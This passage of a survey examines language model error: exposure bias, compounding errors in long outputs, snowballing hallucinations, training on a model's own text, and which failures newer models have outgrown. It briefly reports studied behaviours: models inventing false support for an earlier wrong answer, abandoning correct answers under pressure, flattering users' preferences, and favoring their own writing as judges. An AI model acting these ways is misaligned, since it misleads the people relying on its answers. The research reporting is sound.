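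He et al. also give a reason to expect exposure bias to be mild. Suppose half of all human texts start with A and half with B, but a model starts with A 90 percent of the time. If the model's error is 0.4 after A and zero after B, its average error is 0.2 on human text and 0.36 on its own. For exposure bias to be this large, the model has to be worst at continuing the openings it writes most often. Training is unlikely to produce such a model, because the openings a model overproduces are usually common in its training data, so it should have learned to continue them well.

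Schmidt's objection is right about a perfect model, but no real model is perfect, and the training loss doesn't measure how an imperfect one behaves after its own mistakes. Schmidt also argued that methods meant to fix exposure bias may work by making models generalize better. An early result partly supports this. When Bengio and colleagues replaced some of the preceding words in training with the model's own predictions, its captions improved from 28.8 to 30.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human wording. Using random words instead, which don't resemble the model's own writing, still raised the score to 29.2, so noise alone accounted for some of the improvement.

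### Translation outside the training subject

Schmidt considered translation a poor place to study exposure bias, because the source sentence guides the model, which then depends less on its own earlier words. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that this guidance can fail when the subject is unfamiliar. They trained a German–English system on medical text and tested it on software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1 to 2 percent on medical text and 33 to 35 percent on the other subjects.

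One sentence from the Koran says not to listen to those who deny the truth. The system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets.

To see how this happens, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the system gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable at each step, so a wrong start carried almost no later penalty. On medical text, the gap at the start was much larger, so a wrong start was unlikely.

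This also explains why a wider search made the problem worse. With more beams, beam search is more likely to keep a wrong start long enough for high-probability later tokens to make up for the start's low probability. In the table, "sequence-level training" means further training in which the system writes whole translations and learns from scores that measure how much they overlap with a human translation.

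| Number of beams | Hallucinations, ordinary training | Hallucinations after sequence-level training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is partly to blame for the hallucinations, most of which remained after the new training. That training used the system's own text, but it also scored whole sentences instead of single words. Ranzato and colleagues had listed single-word scoring as a separate problem from exposure bias, and the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The token probabilities are better evidence for the mechanism, since they show directly that the system relied too much on the preceding words and too little on the source.

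### Recent measurements

Researchers still use Arora and colleagues' measure, mainly to study distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher serves as the oracle, so the measure compares the student with the teacher rather than with human text.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, measured this excess error in small models that answer questions about images, using 1,000 examples with answers of more than 100 tokens. With ordinary fine-tuning or standard distillation, the excess rose quickly and then stayed at around 30 percent. Once the excess levels off, the total error grows only in proportion to length, around 30 percent faster than it would on correct text. This is much closer to the recovery that He and colleagues described than to the worst case.

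When Chen and colleagues also trained the student to match the teacher after tokens the student had generated, the excess stayed between −10 and 10 percent. A negative value means the student was closer to the teacher on its own text than on the teacher's. The lower bound $T\varepsilon$ assumes that a model's own text is never easier to continue, so negative values show that it is not a true minimum. Chen and colleagues still regard a negative value as a sign of mismatch, since the student's error depends on whether the student or the teacher generated the preceding text.

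Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, reduced the excess without training on the student's own text. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama students on fixed texts to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final probabilities, and these students had less exposure bias than students from standard distillation. This fits Schmidt's view that better generalization can reduce the mismatch even if the preceding text in training stays the same.

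A percentage alone doesn't show how much harm exposure bias does, because a 30 percent excess is small if the student rarely errs on correct text. The students in both studies had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Current assistants are far larger and have usually had reinforcement learning on their own text, so these figures may not apply to them.

### Audio tokens

Exposure bias can be much larger in models that generate audio. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models with about 20 million parameters to remove noise from speech. A tokenizer turns the noisy recording into tokens, and the model generates the tokens of a clean version one time step at a time. A speech recognizer then transcribes the resulting audio, and the word error rate is the share of words that differ from a transcript of the clean recording.

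| Tokenizer | Correct preceding tokens | The model's own tokens | Own tokens, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% |
| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

With EnCodec and DAC, the error rate doubled when the models had to continue their own output. These tokenizers are designed to preserve every detail of the sound and use four tokens for each time step, and the model predicts all four at once. If each token independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, at least one of the four is wrong 19 percent of the time. The increase was smaller with WavLM, whose tokens capture mainly the words and leave out much of the speaker's voice.

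Part of the gap comes from missing information rather than exposure bias. The correct preceding tokens contain information that the noise has hidden, such as the first half of a word, and a model that continues its own output doesn't have those tokens. But much of the gap was avoidable. As the last column shows, turning off teacher forcing for the final five passes through the training data removed 70 to 85 percent of it.

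A model's earlier output can also change how it interprets new input. In *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that track a speaker's emotions through a conversation and receive their own previous judgment in the prompt. They tested Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 120 short recordings, supplying each of six emotions in turn as the previous judgment. Its accuracy fell from 72.5 percent without a previous judgment to 30.4 percent with one. When the supplied emotion was wrong, the model repeated it 71 percent of the time.

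That drop overstates what happens in use, because five of the six supplied emotions were wrong for each recording. Liu and colleagues also distinguish the effect from ordinary exposure bias, in which an earlier output affects a later prediction, because here the earlier output changes how the model interprets the same audio. Seven of the ten prompts they tried told the model to ignore the previous judgment, but with all ten it still adopted the wrong emotion more than 59 percent of the time.

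## Whether errors multiply in long outputs, and training on a model's own text

Even a rare kind of mistake becomes likely somewhere in a long enough text. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, concluded from this that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, gave the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as

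$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

where $e$ is the chance that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. With $e$ = 0.0001, the probability is 90 percent for 1,000 tokens, 37 percent for 10,000, and about 1 in 22,000 for 100,000. Halving $e$ only doubles the length that a model can manage at a given success rate. LeCun called the problem unfixable without a major redesign, and favors systems that first search for a good answer in an abstract form and then put it into words.

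Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, separates three premises: every token has the same chance of a fatal error, the errors are independent, and no error can be undone.

### Independence and equal risk

LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By September 2025 his slides stated it as a condition, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. At the same average error rate, more texts contain no errors if the errors cluster. A model that averages one error per 10,000 tokens writes about 90 percent of its 1,000-token texts without errors if the errors are independent. If they always come in groups of ten, about 99 percent of the texts have no errors, though the others have many more.

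The probability of a correct text can still decline exponentially when errors aren't independent. If each new token has at least a chance $e$ of ruining a text that is correct so far, the probability that a text of $n$ tokens is correct is at most $(1-e)^n$.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the premise of equal risk. They distinguish key tokens, such as those that state a fact or a logical connection, from the many tokens that grammar and the nearby text almost determine. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens,

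$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They expect $e_{\text{non}}$ to approach zero as the context grows, so that success depends on how fast $k$ grows with length. To compare the possibilities, suppose that 100 of the first 1,000 tokens are key tokens, each with a 0.001 chance of error, and that the other tokens are always right:

| Growth in the number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
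|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| With the square root of length | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| With the logarithm of length | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| None after the first 100 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than in the first row, but their evidence doesn't show this. They cite a finding that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they describe this share as stable. If it is stable, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the decline is exponential again. They also cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99 percent with little loss of accuracy. That result concerns how much context a model needs and doesn't show how many decisions it has to get right. They acknowledge that the framework is a synthesis and that nobody has yet measured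 $k$ and the two error rates together.

There is better evidence that single decisions matter a great deal. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters at the point where they begin a short answer. In 16 to 47 percent of hallucinations by instruction-tuned models, the model had assigned the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 at that point. The share rose with model size, probably in part because larger models less often lack the answer altogether.

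Sampling several answers and choosing the most common one can prevent some of these errors. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each, a single sample is wrong 60 percent of the time, but the most common answer among many samples is almost always right. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of voting raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Voting doesn't help if one wrong answer is more probable than the right one.

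### Whether errors can be undone

The weakest premise is that no error can be undone. In *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, an online discussion, one commenter points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong intermediate answer, then notice and correct it, so the chance of a wrong result rises and then falls.

Miranda suggests modeling this with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a text on track has a chance $e$ of leaving the track at each token, and a text off track has a chance $r$ of returning. The probability of being on track after $n$ tokens is then

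$$P_n=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With $r$ = 0 this is LeCun's formula. With $e$ = 0.0001 and $r$ = 0.01, so that an error lasts 100 tokens on average, the probability of being right at the end never falls below 99 percent, however long the text is. That measure suits a calculation or a program, but someone reading a biography will still see a false date in the second paragraph even if the model corrects it in the tenth.

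An outside check makes recovery from errors more dependable. If a model gets each step of a 100-step job right 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole job correctly 0.6 percent of the time without checks. If a program detects every wrong step and allows up to three attempts at each, the success rate rises to 98.8 percent, with about 5 percent more attempts. This assumes a perfect checker and independent attempts. A checker can be nearly perfect for formal proofs or code, but usually not for historical essays.

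Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to success rates at different lengths, but reports no results. Success on long tasks isn't enough to tell which formula is right, because LeCun's formula allows success at any length if $e$ is small enough. A model that completes million-token jobs 90 percent of the time would need a fatal error rate of about one in ten million tokens if it never recovered. If it often recovered from errors, it could make far more of them.

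Another commenter in the same discussion gives a different reason to expect problems in long outputs. If a model's next-token probabilities differ even slightly from those of human text, its typical output becomes exponentially less probable as human text as it gets longer. This is true, but improbable text isn't necessarily wrong. A careful author who always writes "perhaps" where most people write "maybe" also produces long texts that are very improbable by the standards of other people's writing.

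### A theorem about long outputs

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves an exponential decline without assuming independence. The paper measures the distance between a model's text and a reference text, and calls the output acceptable if the distance stays within a tolerance. It makes two main assumptions. Adding more tokens never brings the two texts closer together, so later text can't undo an error. And as long as the output is still acceptable, the next token has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of exceeding the tolerance by itself. The probability that an output of $L$ tokens is acceptable is then at most

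$$e^{-\epsilon L}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. With $\epsilon$ = 0.0001 and 10,000 tokens, the limit is again 37 percent. Smaller errors use up part of the tolerance, which can make the decline faster.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, because at each step at most a share $1-\epsilon$ of the acceptable texts remain acceptable. The theorem therefore can't show that real models decline this way. Its first assumption fails when a reasoning model corrects itself and only the final answer counts. The second fails if some tokens are practically certain, as Arbuzov and colleagues expect most tokens to be.

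Majumdar also argues that code resists accumulating errors better than poetry, because tokens in code depend mostly on nearby tokens. But for code, the proof shows only that earlier errors speed up the decline at most exponentially, which is also true of poetry. The supporting measurements cover passages of 32 tokens, too short to show what happens when a function defined at the top of a file has the wrong name.

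### Defending a wrong answer

An early error can cause further errors that the model wouldn't make otherwise. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and it always was. The second was about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. In the third, each question listed 12 flights, and the model had to determine whether they connected two cities, which they never did.

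ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" in over 95 percent of cases and then gave reasons. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. When asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 answered no. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballed hallucination" for a false claim that a model generates to support an earlier error but can identify as false when asked about it separately.

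| Questions | Wrong answers, ChatGPT | Wrong answers, GPT-4 | False support recognized, ChatGPT | False support recognized, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 74.8% | 36.9% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 87.0% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 83.4% | 67.4% | 87.0% |

The rates of wrong answers are a poor measure of ability, since every question in a set has the same right answer. A model that tends to answer "no" will score badly on prime numbers even if its knowledge matches another model's. The recognition rates are more informative, though a tendency to answer "no" would raise them too, because "no" was the right response to a false factor or a nonexistent flight.

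These questions require several steps of calculation, and a model that answers immediately has to do them all while producing one token. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, average error rates fell to 9.4 percent for ChatGPT and 3.9 percent for GPT-4. Raising the temperature made almost no difference. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers, and 55 of them contained false supporting claims that it recognized as false when asked about them separately.

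Exposure bias probably explains only part of snowballing, though Zhang and colleagues consider it the likely cause. The first error comes from the model answering too early. The false claims it then invents in support may come from matching human text well, because people who have written "No" normally go on to defend it, and a model that learned this habit perfectly would defend its errors too.

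### Later tests of snowballing

Both of those models are from 2023, but newer models also make more errors after an earlier error, and the pattern changes with model size. Chakrabarti had models write long factual answers and checked each claim. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the rate of false claims after a true one fell from 74 to 29 percent as size increased. But compared with a claim that followed a true one, a claim that followed a false one was 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest.

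Chakrabarti also estimated how the share of false claims changes from the start of an answer to its end. The last column follows from the other two:

| Qwen3 model | False claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 42% |
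| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28% |

The largest model makes the fewest false claims at both the start and the end, so the table doesn't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. Its relative increase is large mainly because it starts from a low rate. In percentage points, the increase is greatest for the 4-billion-parameter model, at about 23, and is 17 for the largest. Some of the increase may also arise because writers, and so models, put the best-known facts first and obscure ones later.

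A false statement in the prompt also makes current models less accurate. *PHRBench* (2026) added either true background or background with one false element to 460 questions on science and programming. Across 18 models, the false versions lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 61.6 to 44.7 percent. Larger models corrected the false element more often, but correcting it and then reaching the right answer remained rare.

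In most of the model families, larger models also lost more points, but they had started with higher accuracy. The four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, each lost about 15 percent of their original accuracy. In Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, the larger models lost a greater share. The test doesn't directly measure snowballing, because the false statement came from the user, and a user's statement may deserve more trust than a model's own guess. GPT-5.2's responses also averaged only 45 tokens, which leaves little room for written self-correction.

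A model can't supply missing facts by writing out its reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two evaluations in which reasoning models hallucinated more on fact-seeking tests such as SimpleQA. Those models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### Mixing in the model's own tokens

One way to reduce exposure bias is to include the model's own text in training. The main methods differ in who writes the preceding text and in what the model learns from:

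| Method | Preceding text | Source of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Human text | The next token of the human text |
| Scheduled sampling | Human text with some of the model's own tokens | The next token of the human text |
| Sequence-level rewards | The model's own text | A score for similarity to a human text |
| On-policy distillation | The model's own text | A stronger model's probabilities for every token |
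| Reinforcement learning in post-training | The model's own text | A score from a checker or a model of human preferences |

Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling in their 2015 paper on the mismatch between training and generation. At each position during training, the model receives either the real previous token or one it predicted itself, chosen at random. It nearly always receives the real token at first, then receives its own predictions more often as training continues. This trains the model to continue after its own mistakes.

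Even when scheduled sampling feeds the model its own prediction, the target still comes from the original text, which can teach the model the wrong continuation. Suppose half of the training texts read "hot tea" and half read "cold beer". If the text is "hot tea" but the model predicts "cold" as the first word, scheduled sampling trains it to write "tea" after "cold". If the model's own word replaces the real one half of the time, "hot" precedes "tea" in only 75 percent of cases and "beer" in the rest. The loss is lowest when the model matches these figures, so it learns to write "beer" after "hot" a quarter of the time, although "hot beer" never occurs in the text. With teacher forcing, the loss is lowest when the model matches the text exactly. Critics call the scheduled sampling objective inconsistent because it lacks this property.

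### Scoring whole texts

Sequence-level training avoids the misplaced targets by scoring finished texts. Ranzato and colleagues introduced it for language generation in the same year. The model writes a whole translation or caption $y$, a program computes a score $R(y)$, often the overlap with a human version, and training raises the expected score:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim P_\theta}\big[R(y)\big]$$

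Suppose a model produces two translations of a sentence, which score 0.6 and 0.2. Training compares each score with their average, 0.4, and so makes every token in the first translation more probable and every token in the second less probable. The text before each token comes entirely from the model, which removes the mismatch between training and generation for the sentences used in training.

The score can be high even when a translation is wrong, since one that leaves out the word "not" can overlap almost completely with the correct one. Because one score covers the whole text, training also rewards bad tokens in a good translation and penalizes good tokens in a bad one. A model with random parameters would rarely write anything that gets a useful score, so developers still begin with teacher forcing.

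Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PSG*, describe the same difficulty in a system that orders short videos for users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. An evaluator scores the list as a whole, but the model has to choose each video in it. They have the model choose two videos at a time, which halves the number of decisions. The bound on the worst-case error grows with the square of that number, so it falls to about a quarter. If the model errs twice as often on a pair as on a single video, the bound only halves.

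### Learning from a stronger model

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The student model writes an answer, and the stronger teacher model computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. A common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{y\sim P_{\text{student}}}\sum_t D\big(P_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

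where $y_{<t}$ is the student's text so far. An answer of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 corrections instead of one score. Unlike in scheduled sampling, each correction fits what the student actually wrote. In Chen and colleagues' small models, training of this kind removed nearly all of the excess error.

The method requires a better model, so it can't by itself improve the strongest one. The teacher may also provide a bad training signal after a student's mistake. If the student has wrongly written that 9677 is not prime, a teacher that tends to stay consistent with earlier text will assign high probability to a made-up factor. The student then learns to follow one error with another, as its teacher does.

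### Reinforcement learning in current post-training

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model learns from its own solutions. This removes more of the mismatch than teacher forcing on corrected examples could, because those solutions contain the mistakes the model actually makes. It also rewards recovery, since a solution in which the model corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer gets the full reward.

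But training reinforces the mistake along with the correction, since both are part of a successful solution. It also rewards solutions that reach the correct answer by chance through faulty reasoning. And as with the right-or-wrong rewards in post-training, it doesn't reward the model for abstaining when it can't find an answer.

The method works best where answers are easy to check. A program can verify the result of a calculation, but checking every claim in a long biography takes much more effort, and a single rating of the whole biography does little to show which date was wrong. Chakrabarti's results are consistent with this. The Llama and OLMo models studied had been through post-training, but the share of false claims still rose as their factual answers went on.

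Training also covers only some of the situations in which people use a model. LeCun said in the 2024 interview that fine-tuning might cover 80 percent or so of what people ask, but not the long tail of unusual requests. This is less of a limit than he suggested, because a model that learns to check its work on one kind of problem can do so on another. Outputs can also be longer than those in training. A model trained on solutions of up to 20,000 tokens has never practiced continuing 200,000 tokens of its own work. The text a model continues may also come from another model or a careless user, as in *PHRBench*.

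Exposure bias originally meant that a model had never trained on its own text, which is no longer true of assistants that have had extensive reinforcement learning. Exposure bias is probably a minor source of error on problems with checkable answers that resemble their training. It is still a defect in long factual writing and in work much longer than the training examples. Nobody seems to have measured its size in a leading model, for example by repeating the 2019 comparison of continuations after human-written and model-written text.

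## Which failures newer and larger models have outgrown

Many of the experiments described so far used models that their developers have since replaced. This is common in AI research because a study often takes longer to run and publish than a company takes to release its next model. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites a study that warned of ethical problems with AI therapy after testing GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. To find out which failures remain, researchers have to repeat the old experiments on new models.

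Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings by running each original paper's setup on 20 models, large and small, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. They measured the effect in each new model relative to the original, so 1 means it is as strong as before and 0 means it is gone. They then fitted a trend line against release date and counted a finding as expired if the line's value for September 30, 2026, was 0.2 or less.

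| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Invented citations, miscounted letters, giving up a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Reversal curse, two-step questions, invented package names, hallucination in niche domains |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favoring some numbers when asked for random ones |

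The other two strengthened findings are that models used as judges prefer their own writing and that models' praise follows the user's preferences. The random-number failure is different in kind from miscounting letters. A model can know what a random number is and still pick the same few numbers far too often, much as GPT-4 concentrated its color associations on fewer options than people did.

### Invented citations and the failures that shrank

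In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55 percent of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invent citations, although some still do.

"Expired" is a fairly generous label. If the effect is the share of fake citations, a fifth of it is 11 percent, so the finding would count as expired even if models still invented one citation in nine. The best models' rate is at or near zero, as Turner (2026) notes in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study.

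This is consistent with the rise in invented references that Zhao and colleagues found in papers up to August 2025, because authors use many models, including old and small ones. They also found that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of these references, so many of them will stay in the literature however good the next models are.

The experiments described earlier also suggest that the reversal curse and the difficulty with two-step questions have shrunk but not disappeared. Reversing a question lowered GPT-5's accuracy much less than GPT-4's, though the two tests differed. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more two-step questions correctly without written reasoning than GPT-4 did. The continued hallucination in niche domains fits the experiments on rare facts, including Smith and colleagues' test of references on obscure topics.

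### How far to trust the verdicts

Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which probably fade faster than most. A paper attracts citations partly because its effect is large and surprising, but some large effects are partly luck and would shrink if the experiment were repeated, even on the same model. Developers also hear about famous failures and can train against them, so obscure ones may last longer. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, the margin of error on the 44 percent would be about 14 percentage points.

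The old prompts may also have entered the training data. So many people have written about the number of Rs in "strawberry" that a model could give the right answer from memory without being able to count letters. Tests of the reversal curse have a similar problem. Articles about the original paper repeat that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, often starting with her name, so the training data for newer models probably contains that fact in both directions. To separate memory from ability, a test needs words and families that nobody has written about in this way.

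Recent models remember much of the research literature. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the titles of papers already peer-reviewed at a conference. It named a first author in 27 cases and was right every time. Such memory doesn't invalidate a test of citations, because remembering papers is much of the skill being tested, but memorized answers to a letter-counting test would make a model seem to have a skill it lacks.

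Old tests can also make new models look worse than they are. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular factuality benchmarks and warned that the world has changed since the answer keys were written. A model can therefore be marked wrong for giving an answer that is now correct.

A change in results may also reflect a change in how a model responds to one particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) raised this objection to an earlier study, which Zou co-authored, of how ChatGPT had changed over time. They found no evidence that it had lost any abilities, but users needed slightly different prompts to bring them out. A model can also appear to improve for this reason. For example, a newer model that simply tended to answer "yes" would seem to have outgrown the snowballing errors about prime numbers.

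Queen and Zou acknowledge that the trend lines hide differences between models. Suppose nine of ten recent models no longer show an effect and the tenth shows it at full strength. Their average is 0.1, well inside the range that counts as expired, but anyone using the tenth model still gets the full effect. Giving up a right answer under pressure is listed as expired, yet Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from September 2024, nearly always did so in the experiment by Dutta, Patil and Bajaj.

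Newer models can also make new errors even as their average score improves. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions in six model families at judging whether a document is relevant to a search. Even where the overall score rose, newer versions misjudged some items that their predecessors had judged correctly.

Results for individual models are also useful because, as Reiter (2026) argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, a problem shared by all the models in a study may be a general one, while a problem in one model may be a quirk. If a finding persists at half strength, every model could have half the problem or half the models could have all of it, and a trend line can look much the same in both cases.

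The estimated lifetimes also need careful interpretation. Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, that the 50 findings date from late 2022 to late 2025 and that the 22 that expired lasted about 16 months on average. The shortest-lived, a tendency to reason too long about simple arithmetic, lasted six weeks. The other 28 have no end date yet, and some were less than a year old when the study ended. About 60 percent of the effects were still visible two years after publication, which is a better guide to how long a typical finding lasts.

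### Newer is not the same as larger

Queen and Zou plotted effects against release date, so their study can show that a failure has faded but not why it faded. A model from 2026 may have more parameters than one from 2023, but it also has different training data and post-training, and usually some training to reason in writing. Developers of the leading models seldom publish parameter counts, and a newer model can be smaller than an older one.

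Separating these causes takes at least four models. Here are invented error rates for an old and a new generation, each with a small and a large model:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Old generation | 60% | 50% |
| New generation | 30% | 20% |

Errors fall by 40 points between the old small model and the new large one, and someone who compares only these two may credit the larger size. Two models aren't enough to separate the effect of size from that of the other changes. The full table of four models shows that size accounts for 10 points and the other changes for 30.

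The missing models are often permanently unavailable because developers shut down old ones. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeated a study whose three GPT models were due to be shut down that year. The new paper tested whether the results held for other model families, but did not try to isolate the effect of a model's architecture.

Developers' reports usually don't fill the gap, even though only developers can retrain a model with a single change. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with public weights and looked for tests of 73 contributions. Only 19 had a controlled comparison with the same model size, data and number of training tokens. Another 20 had a comparison in which other things changed too, and 34 had no comparison at all.

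The cause of the improvement is reasonably clear in a few cases. DeepSeek's V3 couldn't count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but R1 could. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, so the two are the same size and the gain came from training in reasoning. Li found that size helps models remember isolated facts, but that newer training methods don't seem to. Training can therefore fix letter counting in small models too, but they will probably still be unable to give obscure birthdays unless they can look them up.

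### When larger models were less truthful

Size by itself can also make a failure worse. The best-known evidence comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an older benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories that invite common misconceptions. The paper tested four model families, each in several sizes. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

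This fits their account of why models give false answers. GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812, when the correct answer is 152,643. It hadn't learned multiplication well enough from its training text. A model that learns the text better should make fewer such errors, but it should also repeat more of the misconceptions that are common in the text. Lin and colleagues call these repeated misconceptions imitative falsehoods. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied, "You smash a mirror," while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

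The mirror example also shows a complication in the scoring. Any answer that avoided a false statement counted as truthful, including "No comment" and useless replies like the small model's. Lin and colleagues therefore scored separately whether an answer was informative, and on this measure larger models did better. The largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave these results:

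| | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | A person with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| True but uninformative | 37% | 7% |
| False | 42% | 6% |

So part of the trend arose because larger models more often attempted a real answer. That can't explain all of it, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, in which they couldn't be evasive. On that version, a GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was 12 percent less truthful than one with 125 million.

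Another objection is that Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. This makes that model look worse than it would on a fresh set of questions. The selection matters less for the other model families, which showed the same trend. Larger models also did better on questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception, so the phrasing didn't cause their errors.

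*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger models do worse, classifies the TruthfulQA result as unwanted imitation of the training data. It distinguishes this from cases where a model follows a strong pattern from training instead of the prompt. In one such experiment, researchers swapped the meanings of two built-in Python functions. Larger models completed the code less accurately because they kept using the functions' usual meanings, which they had learned from correct training text.

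Larger models at first tended to repeat more misconceptions on TruthfulQA, but models released soon afterwards did better. These included OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web. Lin and colleagues credit the new mechanisms in these models for the gains, though the best model still scored well below humans. They had suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would help more than increasing their size alone. Current scores on the benchmark are hard to interpret because its questions and answers have been online since 2021.

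Something like the old pattern still appears in newer models when only size changes. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models and found that the errors a model repeated in every sample did not become rarer with size, although other errors did. However, these repeated errors are not necessarily popular misconceptions.

In other comparisons within a model family, larger Gemma 3 models stored more facts than smaller ones, and larger Qwen3 models made fewer false claims in long answers. Even these comparisons may not fully isolate the effect of size, because developers often train their smaller models on less text or teach them to imitate a larger one.

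None of these recent comparisons reports how often models of each size abstain, so they don't show whether a larger model guesses less when it lacks the answer. TruthfulQA measured something close to this, and its larger models answered more often and were more often wrong. But those models had little or no training in when to abstain. A modern version of the test would compare models of several sizes with the same training data and post-training, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.
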